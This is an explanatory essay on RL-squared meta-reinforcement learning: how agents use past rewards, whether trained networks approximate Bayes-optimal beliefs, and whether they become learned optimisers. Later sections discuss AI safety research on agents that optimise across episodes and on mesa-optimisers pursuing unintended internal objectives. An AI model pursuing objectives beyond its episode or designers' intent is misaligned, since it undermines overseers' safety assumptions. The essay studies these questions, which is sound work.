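The value of observing past rewards can't be negative, since an agent can always ignore them. It is zero when the best action, given the rest of the history, is the same whatever the past rewards were. Past rewards help only if the tasks differ in which actions earn reward and the rest of the history doesn't reveal which actions those are.

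Duan and colleagues make the stronger claim that an agent whose tasks require different strategies is "forced to integrate all the information it has received", including past rewards. This is true of their bandit tasks, but not of tasks where the agent can already tell what to do from its observations, such as a maze with a visible target.

Two environments in *MAMBA* differ in whether the reward adds information to the agent's other observations. In one, a simulated humanoid has to walk in a hidden direction and earns reward in proportion to its speed in that direction. Its movements look the same whichever direction is correct, so the agent needs the reward to find the direction, and in principle a single step could be enough. In the other, a point robot has to find a hidden door in a circular wall, and the reward is 0 inside the room and 1 outside. The robot's position already shows whether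 it has got out, so the reward repeats that information.

### What happens without the reward input

The easiest bandit in the experiments by Wang and colleagues has the same payout rates as the two-pull example, 0.9 and 0.1. The good arm is chosen at random, and each trial has 100 pulls. Without the reward input, their agent performed at chance even on this bandit.

They also tested a task where the network does receive observations. An action in the first state leads to one of two further states, usually the same one, and the network observes which state it has reached. One of the two states gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better one varies between trials. Without the reward input, performance was again at chance, because the network had no information about which state was better.

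As with the two levers of the opening example, training could not have lifted these agents above chance, so the experiments mainly confirm that nothing else in the input gave the answer away. The same goes for the test by Rimon and colleagues, who removed the reward from MAMBA's observations in the three-room grid. The return fell from 156.2 to 11.5, compared with 108.0 for an ordinary RL-squared agent that did receive reward. (The remaining 11.5 needn't reflect any adaptation, because a fixed tour of the corners, where the goals are, would also collect some reward.)

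Tasks with partial clues are more informative. In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the previous reward from the inputs of an agent that learns from stored recordings. In the offline test, the agent inferred the task from existing recordings of that task, while in the online test it had to collect its own experience. For a running robot with a hidden target speed, removing the reward lowered performance in both tests, and more so online. For a point robot that earns reward only near a hidden target, performance fell slightly offline and substantially online.

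Qian and colleagues explain that the timing of rewards carries information about the task even when most of them are zero, and that this information helps most when the agent has to explore for itself. The derivation suggests a further reason. The policies that produced the recordings depended on the task, so a recorded route can hint at where the target was, but an agent's own first steps in a new task cannot.

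Ni and colleagues compared many versions of a recurrent agent, with and without reward among the inputs, mostly on tasks that were not meta-RL. In one of these tasks, a simulated walker has to move forward but can't observe its speed directly. Adding past rewards to the inputs raised the average return from 981.6 to 1,345.0. Since there is only one task, the rewards help by providing information about the walker's speed, which is part of the hidden state, rather than by identifying the task.

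The gain of 363 needs some caution, because Ni and colleagues picked the walker as the task where the change of inputs made the largest difference, and the gain is about as large as the standard deviation of 339 between the four training runs without reward. They also found improvements in other tasks with hidden speeds. But the benchmark has four tasks that hide speeds and four that hide positions and angles, and the version with the best average score across all eight did not use reward.

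Their meta-RL results fit the derivation well. In one task, the agent has to find a hidden goal on a semicircle, and the best version received observations, rewards and a termination flag, but not its previous actions. In another, the goal never changes, but an unknown wind pushes the agent off course. The best version there received its previous actions but not its rewards, which makes sense because subtracting the intended movement from the actual one gives the wind exactly. On a benchmark of robots with unknown density, friction and motor power, they tried adding rewards, but the best version used observations alone. The best of many versions may owe part of its lead to luck, so these results support the pattern but don't measure how much each input contributes.

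### Credit for a sacrifice

So far the agent has only had to use rewards it happened to receive. It may also have to give up some reward to learn something, and whether training favours this depends on where the sum Gₜ ends.

Wang and colleagues built a bandit with 11 arms. One of the first ten arms, the target, gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm gives a reward between 0.1 and 1 that encodes the target's position, so 0.2 means the target is arm 2. A trial lasts five pulls. On the first pull, the eleventh arm gives 0.55 on average, and each of the other arms gives 1.4 on average.

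If training scored each pull separately, it would favour the first ten arms, which pay 1.4 on average, over the eleventh, which pays 0.55. But over the whole trial, an agent that pulls the eleventh arm once and then the target four times collects an average of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55. An agent that tries the first ten arms in turn until it finds the target averages 11. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and then stayed with the target, whereas Thompson sampling, even with the true prior, searched through the possible targets.

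This requires both roles of reward. The network has to receive the payout of 0.2 as an input so that it can choose arm 2 on the second pull. Training then has to use the rewards of 5 as multipliers on the first pull, including the last one, which arrives four steps later.

Early in training, before the network can decode the payout, pulling the eleventh arm only lowers the reward, by 0.85 on average, so the gradient pushes the agent away from it. But the agent can learn the code only if it keeps pulling that arm by chance. Wang and colleagues gave the agent a bonus for random choices, which they reduced to zero over training, and presented the previous reward in a format that was easier to decode. Both changes probably helped, although the paper doesn't include results without them.

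*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) compares the two objectives in an experiment. Unlike RL-squared, its method learns a reward function for training new agents over a "lifetime" of many episodes, but its objective can likewise sum rewards over one episode or the whole lifetime. In one task, picking up an unfamiliar object may end the episode with a negative reward and still be worthwhile, because the agent then knows what the object is worth. The episodic objective penalises such an attempt. Replacing the lifetime sum with the episodic one reduced performance in this task and in two others that required exploration across episodes.

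In RL-squared, an agent that does badly in its first episode to do well in its second is doing what its objective rewards. Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* proposes a test for cross-episode objectives in an environment where the agent can use a side channel to raise its reward in the next episode. If training scores each episode separately, unlike in RL-squared, the gradient gives the agent no credit for using the channel. An agent that used it anyway would be a problem for safety methods such as amplification and debate, which rely on systems that don't optimise beyond the current episode.

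In RL-squared, the corresponding boundary is the end of the trial, where both the sum Gₜ and the agent's memory end. An equivalent test would let the agent act in one trial to raise its reward in the next, where the task is newly drawn. Exploration within a trial is not evidence of how the agent would behave in that test.

Hubinger also suggests trying population-based training, which adds a selection process on top of the gradient by training many agents side by side and replacing the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. An agent that boosts its own next episode would look stronger and be copied more often, even though no single gradient update credited the boost. A commenter on the post describes an extreme training scheme that scrambles the weights after every failed episode and otherwise leaves them unchanged. One would expect this scheme to eventually produce an agent that tries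 to succeed in future episodes, because the weights of other agents would have been scrambled. The commenter later added that this need not hold for gradient descent.

The incentive to explore in RL-squared is explicit in its objective, which sums reward over the whole trial. This differs from what AI safety researchers such as David Krueger call hidden incentives, where training favours behaviour that the stated objective doesn't show. A designer could remove the incentive to explore by stopping the sum Gₜ at the end of each episode, while keeping the memory and the reward input. Training would still teach the agent to use rewards from earlier episodes as evidence, but would no longer reinforce giving up reward in one episode to learn something useful for the next.

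## What does the trained network work out from past rewards?

Outer training strengthens any response to past rewards that raises the return later in the trial. If training reached its optimum, the network would follow the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected return for an agent that knows the task distribution but not the current task. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the argument for this.

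### Bayes' rule by counting

In the earlier bandit with payout rates of 0.9 and 0.1, each arm is equally likely to be the good one. Over 1,000 training trials in which the agent pulls arm 1 first, arm 1 is good in about 500 and pays on the first pull in about 450 of those. It is bad in the other 500 or so and pays on the first pull in about 50 of those. The first pull therefore pays in about 500 trials, and arm 1 is the good arm in about 450 of them, or 90%.

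The network has had the same inputs in all 500 of these trials, so its action probabilities must be the same in each. The policy that earns the most across the 500 is the best policy for someone who is 90% sure that arm 1 is good. The 90% is the share of trials with this history in which arm 1 is good, so nobody has to calculate it separately. The same holds for every other history. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes' rule".

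An explicit version of the calculation keeps a belief state, here a probability b(M) for each possible task M. After an action a takes the agent from state s to state s′ and produces a reward r, the new belief is

b′(M) ∝ b(M) · P(s′ | s, a, M) · P(r | s, a, s′, M)

where ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1. This is a simplified form of the update that Alver and Precup use, for tasks that stay fixed during a trial and an agent that can see the state. The last factor contains everything the observed reward contributes. It is the probability of getting that reward if M were the task. The agent's choice of action is not evidence in itself, because the agent made it without knowing the task.

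In the bandit there is no state to observe, so the middle factor drops out. Suppose the agent pulls arm 1 and it pays:

- If arm 1 is good: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- If arm 2 is good: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

Dividing by the total of 0.50 gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the same as the count. The expected payout of arm 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.82, the limit for the second pull in the two-pull example. If the agent pulls arm 1 again and gets nothing, the two products are 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9, which are equal, so both probabilities return to 0.5. A second payout would raise the first probability to 0.81/0.82, about 99%.

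A reward of 0 can change the agent's belief about which task it is in as much as a reward of 1 can, because a reward affects the update only through how probable it is under each task.

The order of the results makes no difference either. The agent needs only one number, the count of results that favoured arm 1 minus the count that favoured arm 2. A summary that keeps everything relevant to future choices is called a sufficient statistic, and according to Ortega and colleagues, a fully trained network's memory has to hold one. They illustrate this with a network that predicts coin tosses. The ideal predictor needs only the number of heads and tails so far, so it ends up in the same state after heads-then-tails as after tails-then-heads. Plotted in two dimensions, the trained network's memory states form nearly the same grid as the ideal predictor's states.

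### From a belief to a choice

A belief alone doesn't determine what to do. In the 0.9/0.1 bandit, both arms are equally informative, so the agent can simply pull the one that is more likely to be good. Other bandits involve a trade-off between immediate reward and information. Suppose arm A is known to pay 55% of the time, while arm B's payout rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With one pull left, A is better, at 0.55 against 0.5. With two pulls left, taking A twice earns 1.10 on average. Trying B first earns an average of only 0.5 on that pull, but the agent can use the result to choose the next one. If B pays, its expected rate rises to 2/3, so the agent stays with B. If it doesn't, the rate falls to 1/3, so the agent switches to A. The average total is 0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55, or about 1.108, slightly better than 1.10.

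The general rule for the value of an action a, given a belief b, is

Q(a, b) = Σᵣ P(r | a, b) · [ r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(a′, b′) ]

where b′ is the belief after seeing r. Each possible reward appears twice in this formula. It counts as a payoff, and it also changes the belief on which later choices depend.

A network can follow this policy without doing the calculation, which grows quickly with the number of pulls left. Training may have given it only the results, as a mapping from memory states to action probabilities. Ortega and colleagues call updates of this kind amortised, meaning that the computation happened in advance, during training. We can't tell from its score whether a network plans with expected rewards or has stored the right response to each belief.

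The theory also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of its objective and that the network can represent the optimal policy. Ortega and colleagues call the first condition "a very strong assumption". On bandits with 500 pulls, for example, the network that Duan and colleagues trained by RL did worse than a strategy that the same architecture could learn by imitation, so RL training had not reached the optimum.

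### Trained networks against the optimum

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 small tasks whose optimal behaviour can be computed. In ten of them, the network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as coin tosses with an unknown bias. These tasks have no reward input and test only the belief update. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with payouts of 0 or 1 and two with payouts drawn from a bell curve. Every trial lasted 20 steps. The networks were LSTMs with 32 units for the prediction tasks and 256 for the bandits.

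For the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues measured the distance between the network's probabilities and the optimal ones at each step. For bandits, they instead compared the network's average total reward with that of an agent that follows the Gittins index, because several policies can be equally good. By these measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents. In the bandits, this means that they got nearly the same average total reward, though they may have made different choices.

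They also repeated the training ten times for each task, with different random initial weights. The policies differed early in training and then approached the optimal one along similar paths. This is good evidence that training tends to converge on the optimal policy for tasks of this size. Wang and colleagues found a gap between their agents and the Gittins index, but that doesn't conflict with this result because their trials had 100 pulls.

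Mikulik and colleagues also asked whether the networks reach their decisions in the same way as the optimal agent. They treated both as state machines, systems that change internal state with each input and produce an output from each state. One machine simulates another if every state of the second has a counterpart in the first, such that the two pass through matching states and give the same outputs when they receive the same inputs. If each machine can simulate the other, they are computationally equivalent.

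When memories are real-valued, the two agents' states can match only approximately. Mikulik and colleagues gave both agents the same history of actions and rewards, and trained a separate network to translate one agent's states into the other's. They measured the error of the translation (state dissimilarity) and how much behaviour changes when an agent acts from the translated state (output dissimilarity).

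The optimal agent simulated the trained networks well on both measures. In the other direction, the translated states were usually close, but the outputs often differed noticeably. Mikulik and colleagues think the networks store more than they need. The optimal predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the network may be in two different states, and a single state can't be translated into two. Training doesn't penalise such duplicates as long as they lead to the same behaviour.

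Part of the mismatch may also come from the method. A bandit network's memory has 512 values, and the translation sets only the few directions in which the memory varies most. It fills in the rest with their averages, which may produce memory states that the network never reaches on its own.

A larger problem is that state dissimilarity was often no lower for trained networks than for untrained ones. An untrained recurrent network with random weights tends to map each history to a different memory state. That state retains the whole history in a disorganised form, so a flexible translator can recover the belief from it. Recovering a belief from a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that training put it there or that the network uses it. Evidence from outputs is stronger because outputs show what the network does with its state.

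In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Hou and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to a wider range of tasks. These included bandits whose payout rates change, a cart that has to find a hidden goal, and the Tiger problem, in which an agent chooses between two doors. One door hides a treasure that gives a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger that gives a penalty of 100. The agent can listen for the tiger before choosing, for a penalty of 1. RL-squared earned close to the optimal return in most of these tasks, but its memory did not match the compact belief state.

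Kuo and colleagues compared RL-squared with a network of the same size whose memory was trained only to predict the next observation and reward, while a separate part learned to choose actions by policy gradient. The predictive network's memory states matched the optimal beliefs much more closely. It also reached near-optimal returns in the hardest version of the Tiger problem, where RL-squared did not. Training on reward alone seems to produce good decisions on simple tasks without producing memory states that closely match the optimal beliefs, so the Bayesian description fits RL-squared agents' behavior better than it fits how they store information.

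### Does the memory hold the identity of the task?

Alver and Precup tested what RL-squared keeps in its memory by training a control agent for comparison. They erased the control agent's memory after every episode and, from the second episode onwards, told it which task it was in instead. They named it RL¹ because it could not carry what it learned from one episode to the next. If RL-squared uses its memory mainly to remember which task it is in, the two agents should behave alike.

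In the bandit where only one lever gave a reward, both agents averaged 9.5 points out of 10. The second environment was a corridor with a goal worth 10 points at one end. The agent started between the two ends, saw its own position and had two episodes to reach the goal. Both agents searched in the first episode and walked straight to the goal in the second, averaging 15.5 steps. The results cover 20 training runs for each agent.

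This suggests that the memory carries the task's identity, and it shows that the identity is enough to produce the behaviour. It doesn't show that the memory can hold degrees of belief, because the experiment never required the network to represent being, for example, 90% sure. Each environment had only two tasks, the same ones in training and testing, and its rewards were deterministic. One pull of a lever or one visit to an end of the corridor therefore revealed the task, and the belief jumped from one half to 0 or 1.

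The tasks are so small that an agent could solve them without a memory. In the bandit, the network receives the last lever and its payout as inputs, and these identify the paying lever. In the corridor, an agent could repeat its last move and turn around at dead ends. It would find the goal in the first episode, and its last move would still be in the right direction at the start of the second. Alver and Precup say that informative experiments require this kind of simplicity, which is fair, but the bandits of Mikulik and colleagues are the better test of graded beliefs.

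Alver and Precup also use their account to explain why RL-squared does badly when rewards are rare. They argue that the agent can't update its belief about the task without a reward, which is a little too strong, because a reward of 0 also updates the belief whenever some of the possible tasks would have given a reward at that point. For example, finding no reward in a corner of a maze rules out a goal there. However, each such result may rule out very little, and in that case training provides only a weak signal for learning what a reward of 0 means.

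### Reward as a message

The same reward can have different implications in different task distributions, and agents can learn the interpretation that suits their training tasks. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on bandits with two unrelated arms and others on bandits with linked arms, whose payout rates always add up to 1. A payout from arm 1 is evidence that arm 2 has a low payout rate if the arms are linked, but gives no information about arm 2 if they are unrelated. When tested on linked arms, the agents trained on linked arms did about as well as the Gittins index and better than the agents trained on unrelated arms. They did worse than those agents on unrelated arms.

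The clearest example is the 11-armed bandit, in which one of the first ten arms is the target. The target gives 5 points and the other nine give 1, while the eleventh arm gives a tenth of the target's number. Over five pulls, pulling the eleventh arm first and then the target averages 20.55 points, compared with 11 for searching the first ten arms. The search is equally likely to find the target on each of the five pulls, with probability one tenth each, for totals of 25, 21, 17, 13 and 9 points. In the other half of trials it fails and totals 5, so the average is 85/10 + 5/2 = 11.

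Before the first pull, each of the ten arms has a probability of 0.1 of being the target. If arm 3 pays 1, its updated probability is 0 and that of each of the other nine is 1/9. But a payout of 0.2 from the eleventh arm is possible only if arm 2 is the target, so arm 2's probability rises to 1 and the rest fall to 0.

The network has to use the size of this payout to identify the target arm, not to judge how good an action is. Whether the payout is 0.2 or 0.9, the agent can expect the same 20 points from its remaining four pulls. It should next pull an arm it has never tried, which a rule that only repeats well-paid actions would not find. The meaning of a payout also depends on which arm it came from. A payout of 1 means that arm 10 is the target if it came from the eleventh arm, but that arm 10 is not the target if it came from arm 10 itself.

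The trained agent handled all this, but its input format made the code easier to read. The reward was one-hot encoded, with a separate input for each possible payout, which made it more like a label than a quantity. Kuo and colleagues ran nearly the same bandit without this format. Their RL-squared agent still learned to pull the informative arm first, but it did not consistently use the information it gained. Their agent with the predictive memory learned the whole strategy. An RL-squared agent can therefore learn to interpret a reward as a code, but training doesn't reliably produce this ability.

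Wang and colleagues found a less artificial example in a task adapted from the psychologist Harry Harlow's experiments with monkeys. The agent sees two unfamiliar pictures and selects one by turning towards it. One picture is worth 1 point and the other −1. The same pair appears for up to ten rounds, with the pictures' positions varying at random. The first choice is a guess. From the second round on, the successful agents always chose the right picture, even if they had picked the wrong one first. A reward of −1 was as useful to them as a reward of 1, because either one shows which picture is good. Success depended heavily on the random initial weights. With the best settings, 43% of training runs reached the maximum score.

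### When the task keeps changing

In the tasks described so far, an old reward is as informative as a new one. Wang and colleagues also trained agents on bandits whose payout rates change during the trial, slowly in some trials and quickly in others. The agent can tell which kind of trial it is in only from its rewards.

The belief update then needs an extra step between pulls. If the agent is 90% sure that arm 1 is the good one, and the good arm has a 10% chance of switching before the next pull, the belief becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. With only a 1% chance of switching, it stays at about 0.89. Beliefs drift back towards one half more quickly in a fast-changing trial, so the latest result should count for more.

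A simple learning rule from psychology, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, expresses the same idea with a learning rate α. It keeps an estimate V of each arm's payout and moves it towards each new reward:

V ← V + α · (r − V)

At α = 0.5, the latest reward makes up 50% of the estimate, and the reward from three pulls earlier makes up about 6%. At α = 0.1, the two shares are 10% and about 7%, so a reward's influence fades more slowly.

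Wang and colleagues fitted this rule to their agent's choices in blocks of ten trials. The fit was better when each block could have its own learning rate, and the fitted rates were higher where the payouts changed quickly. As a check, they ran the same analysis on choices from a Rescorla-Wagner learner with a fixed rate of 0.5 and correctly found no such variation. The agent also had lower regret than this learner, UCB and Thompson sampling.

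The fitted learning rate describes how strongly recent rewards influence the agent's choices. It is not a setting of the training algorithm, because the network's weights were frozen during these tests. For this influence to vary between trials, the network must have estimated from the pattern of rewards how fast the task was changing, as well as which arm was better. The fitted rule only approximates the agent's behavior, since the fit improved when Wang and colleagues allowed for some choices that estimated value did not explain.

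### Who gets the credit for a payout?

The two-step task tests whether the agent credits a reward to the right cause. One of two states gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the agent has to find out which is which. Action 1 leads to state A 75% of the time and to state B otherwise, and action 2 has the opposite probabilities. Suppose the agent takes action 1, ends up in B, and receives a reward. Action 2 is more likely to lead back to B, even though action 1 came before the reward.

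Neuroscientists use this task to separate two kinds of learning. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and raises it after a reward. A model-based learner uses knowledge of where actions lead. Their predictions for the next first choice differ after rare transitions:

| Last transition | Result | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Reward | Repeats | Repeats |
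| Rare | Reward | Repeats | Switches |
| Common | No reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare | No reward | Switches | Repeats |

Wang and colleagues trained the agent with a model-free algorithm, but its choices followed the model-based pattern, as the belief update predicts. After a single reward in B, the agent should be 90% sure that B is the better state. Action 2 then has an expected payout of 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.66, compared with 0.34 for action 1.

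The model-based pattern rules out the simplest account of how the network uses reward, in which a reward just makes the preceding action more likely. It doesn't show that the network plans ahead. The transition probabilities were the same in every trial, so outer training could teach the network the right response to each belief, such as taking action 2 whenever B is probably the better state. An agent with that habit would produce the same pattern without reasoning about transitions. Wang and colleagues warn that the pattern has other possible interpretations.

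### Looking inside the networks

Since behaviour leaves open how a network arrives at its choices, some researchers have looked for the relevant quantities in its internal activity. One candidate is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which many RL algorithms use to learn values:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the return the learner expected from state s, and r + γV(s′) is the reward it received plus the discounted return it expects from the next state. The temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), is positive when things go better than expected. The recent studies examine transformers rather than the recurrent networks of the original RL-squared agents, so their findings apply to those agents only by analogy.

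In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict text. They told it to maximise reward in a text version of a two-step task with fixed payouts. It played 30 rounds, with its earlier choices and rewards in its context. Its choices in the first seven rounds were random, to help it explore. It did clearly better than chance and often found the best strategy, but a version with 8 billion parameters did not.

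To examine the model's internal activity, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break this activity down into features, few of which are active at a time. One feature about halfway through the model had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error of a standard RL algorithm fitted to the model's choices. When they switched this feature off, the model played significantly worse and less like that algorithm. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation did not make the model's choices less like the algorithm's.

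A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variation, and this feature was the best match among many. The intervention makes the finding more convincing because it shows that the feature has some effect on the choices. In another experiment, the model predicted the moves of an RL agent in a grid. It predicted the same moves less accurately when Demircan and colleagues replaced the rewards in its context with random ones, so it was using the rewards and not just copying patterns of movement.

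TD-like features can also appear when there are no rewards. Demircan and colleagues gave the model long sequences of names generated by a random walk on a hidden network, and found features that tracked TD errors for predictions of which names would follow. These features may reflect a general method of learning to predict, which the model applies to rewards when its context contains them.

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small transformer specifically for in-context adaptation. Through supervised training, it learned to predict the best move from a given position in a new grid or branching maze, using a record of exploratory moves and their rewards there. With a single reward in its context, it reached nearly the highest possible return in new grids. In over 60% of tests, it took a shortcut that was not in the record, compared with 2% for random choices.

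A standard RL algorithm trained on the same records did worse because TD updates never carry the value of the reward back to positions that appear in the record only after the last reward, on the way out. The transformer could still find its way from such positions, apparently because it had learned that moves can be reversed. Fang and Rajan analyzed its internal activity and concluded that it stores partial results alongside its memories of individual moves and retrieves them when it has to decide, which is neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. Networks that adapt to observed reward can therefore use different algorithms, and we can't infer from a TD-like signal in one network how another works.

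A network can also contain an estimate of reward without observing any. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to predict reward from a language model's internal activity while the model solves a problem. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the model doesn't receive it in its context. The probe worked about as well with less than 1% of the model's internal values, which they call value neurons. Another small group, which they call dopamine neurons after the brain cells that signal errors in predicted reward, tracks sudden changes in the chance of success. Their activity rises when the model finds a key step and falls when it makes a mistake.

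When Xu and colleagues set the value neurons to zero in one layer at a time, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers. Removing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. In one of these layers, removing the value neurons changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than four points. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because some of the chosen neurons may have unusually large values, and removing such neurons could disrupt reasoning for reasons unrelated to reward.

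Even if the finding holds up, these neurons estimate a future result from the model's own progress on a problem, whereas an RL-squared agent's memory combines rewards that have already arrived. Both could be described as representing reward, but only the agent's memory depends on observed rewards. Finding value estimates with a probe isn't enough to show which of the two a network has.

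## Is the trained network running a learning algorithm of its own?

The name RL-squared implies that reinforcement learning has produced a network that does reinforcement learning itself. Near-optimal scores don't show whether this is true, because a network can reach them either by working out each choice as it goes or by using responses already worked out during training. AI safety researchers care about the difference because a network that runs its own search also has an objective for that search, which may not be the one its designers intended.

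### Adapting, learning and searching

The usual definition of an optimiser comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). An optimiser is a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A trained network that does this is called a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser. The definition concerns what happens inside the system, not how well it performs. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

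This definition helps separate three claims about RL-squared. The weakest is that the network adapts in context, which the bandit experiments establish. A stronger claim is that the network runs a learning algorithm, a general procedure for improving behaviour from reward that would also work on tasks unlike those in training. The third claim is that the network searches for actions using an internal objective. This differs from learning, because a chess program can search through moves without learning from the game, and a network could learn from rewards by a fixed update rule without comparing plans.

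Some researchers define a learning algorithm more loosely. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a policy with memory takes in the whole history and outputs an action, just as an RL algorithm does, so it "effectively functions as an RL algorithm". By this definition, every RL-squared agent runs a learning algorithm, but that means little more than that the agent adapts. It also doesn't imply that the network has a separate learning component. Hoppmann and Scholz note that the division of RL-squared into inner and outer learning stages is theoretical, since a single recurrent network represents the whole policy.

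Hubinger and colleagues describe RL-squared somewhat inconsistently. In a footnote, they write that work such as Duan and colleagues' shows that recurrent networks can learn optimisation algorithms. Later, they write more cautiously that Duan, Wang and their co-authors "claim" to have trained networks that do their own learning, and they call this research the closest machine learning has come to producing mesa-optimisers. The cautious wording is easier to defend, because neither group showed that its network searches.

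### The argument over Botvinick's result

In 2020 Adam Scholl summarised an interview with Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, in a post on the forum LessWrong, *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*. According to the post, Botvinick's group had trained a recurrent network on a series of related tasks and was surprised to find that the network had developed a second learning algorithm. Botvinick thought this would happen whenever an RL algorithm trains the weights of a system with memory on a series of similar tasks. Scholl called the result a "relatively clear example of mesa-optimization", but later added a note that some commenters disagreed.

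The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called the result "extremely basic RL theory". An agent that can't see which arm is better has to base its choices on what it has observed so far, so any training method that works will produce a policy that explores first and then uses what it has found. Shah objected that readers were treating a predictable result as important new evidence. He didn't deny that the network learns through changes in its activity, and he accepted "a separate learning algorithm" as a reasonable description. Another commenter added that the experiments show nothing about the network's internal structure, which the definition of a mesa-optimiser depends on.

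Nevan Wichers suggested a simple rule that might explain the behaviour in a task with two images. In 90% of cases, the agent picks the image that led to the highest reward in the last ten steps, and otherwise it picks at random. An agent following this rule wouldn't need to consider and evaluate possible actions.

An even simpler rule is to repeat a choice that was rewarded and switch after one that wasn't. In the bandit with reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this rule picks the good arm with probability 0.9 on every pull after the first, whichever arm it pulled before, and so earns about 82 points in 100 pulls. An agent that counts how many results have favoured each arm, and pulls the arm that is ahead, pulls the wrong arm less than once on average and earns about 89 points. An observer can distinguish the two strategies by their behaviour, but the better one only has to track a single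 number that goes up or down by one, so optimal play on this bandit is poor evidence of a sophisticated inner algorithm.

The 11-armed bandit and the two-step task showed that rules this simple can't explain everything the agents do. According to a reply to Wichers, these networks learn to track a summary of past results sufficient for optimal decisions, not just the last winner, but a fairly simple decision rule can then use this summary. Wichers was probably wrong about how simple the network's use of reward is, but he was right that the behaviour doesn't require search.

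### Why would training produce a second learner?

The definition by Hubinger and colleagues also excludes goal-directed systems that don't search. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski distinguishes selection, which searches through candidates for a good one, from control. The standard example of control is a thermostat, which steers the temperature towards a target without comparing plans. An RL-squared agent could do something similar with reward, which would make it a controller but not a learned optimiser.

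In a later essay about the Botvinick result, Demski asked why training would produce an inner learner. The outer algorithm already estimates values and steers the agent towards reward, so it seems odd for the network to repeat the work. Demski suggested two possible reasons. If rewards are rare, an inner learner could give itself faster feedback by using its own reward function. Or the outer algorithm might learn too slowly, and an inner learner could adjust its own learning rate.

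Commenters proposed a more basic reason, which is that the outer algorithm can update the weights only after the agent has acted. If a good action depends on something the agent has to discover during the trial, the network itself has to use that discovery. One commenter objected that a designer could update the weights after every step, and expected a network with memory to learn to adapt even then. This commenter thought that small changes to the weights are a clumsy way to keep track of a single task, whereas the memory can change in whatever way is useful.

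The earlier bandit examples support this last explanation. One rewarded pull barely changed the weights, and across many trials the updates in favour of each lever cancelled out, so only the memory could hold information specific to the current task. The idea that rare rewards lead the network to invent its own reward function has no such support. RL-squared does badly when rewards are rare, although this doesn't prove that a larger network would never invent one.

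Hubinger and colleagues give a different argument, about when it pays for a network to search. Suppose that outer training has a fixed amount of effort P to spend, and that the environment contains N situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training can tune a response for each situation in advance. It can also build a network that does an amount x of optimisation itself in whatever situation it meets, at a cost of f(x). The total effort that benefits each situation is then

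(P − f(x)) / N + x

Only the first term shrinks as N grows, because training has to divide the tuning among all the situations, while the network applies all of x to the situation in front of it. Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best x is 1, and tuning supplies 49.5 of the 50.5 units. With 20 situations, the best x is 10, which leaves none of the budget for tuning.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it can't predict whether any particular network searches. It does suggest that training on a bandit with two possible tasks is unlikely to produce a learned optimiser, since a small set of stored responses can cover both tasks. The Adaptive Agent's more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks would favour search more, at least if they need many different policies.

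Memory also makes complex internal algorithms easier to run, because the network can save intermediate results. Hubinger and colleagues describe a network that keeps its memory across episodes as "completely hypothetical". But RL-squared keeps its memory across episodes within a trial, if "episode" is used as Duan and colleagues use it. Each small change to the weights generally has to improve performance, so gradient descent may still fail to find a network that searches if half of a search algorithm is no more useful than none.

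### How common are the conditions?

Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) argues that RL-squared is the normal outcome of RL training rather than a special design. The post, from an AI safety company, names four conditions:

- The agent's observations correlate with reward.
- Its observations correlate with its past actions.
- It has a memory that lasts over time.
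- It trains on a distribution of tasks.

Conjecture argues that most RL training meets all four conditions. Even a network without memory can sometimes store information by changing its environment, but this is harder to learn because the training algorithm can't trace gradients through the environment.

The first condition doesn't require reward as an input. A robot that can see its target observes something that correlates with reward, and it can learn from experience whether its last movement brought it closer. Conjecture notes that bandits are an exception, because their observations don't reveal the reward, but considers them rarer or less interesting for safety. Conjecture therefore uses "RL²" for a much wider class than agents that observe their reward. If its argument is right, removing the reward input would not prevent in-context adaptation in most environments, although it does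 in bandits.

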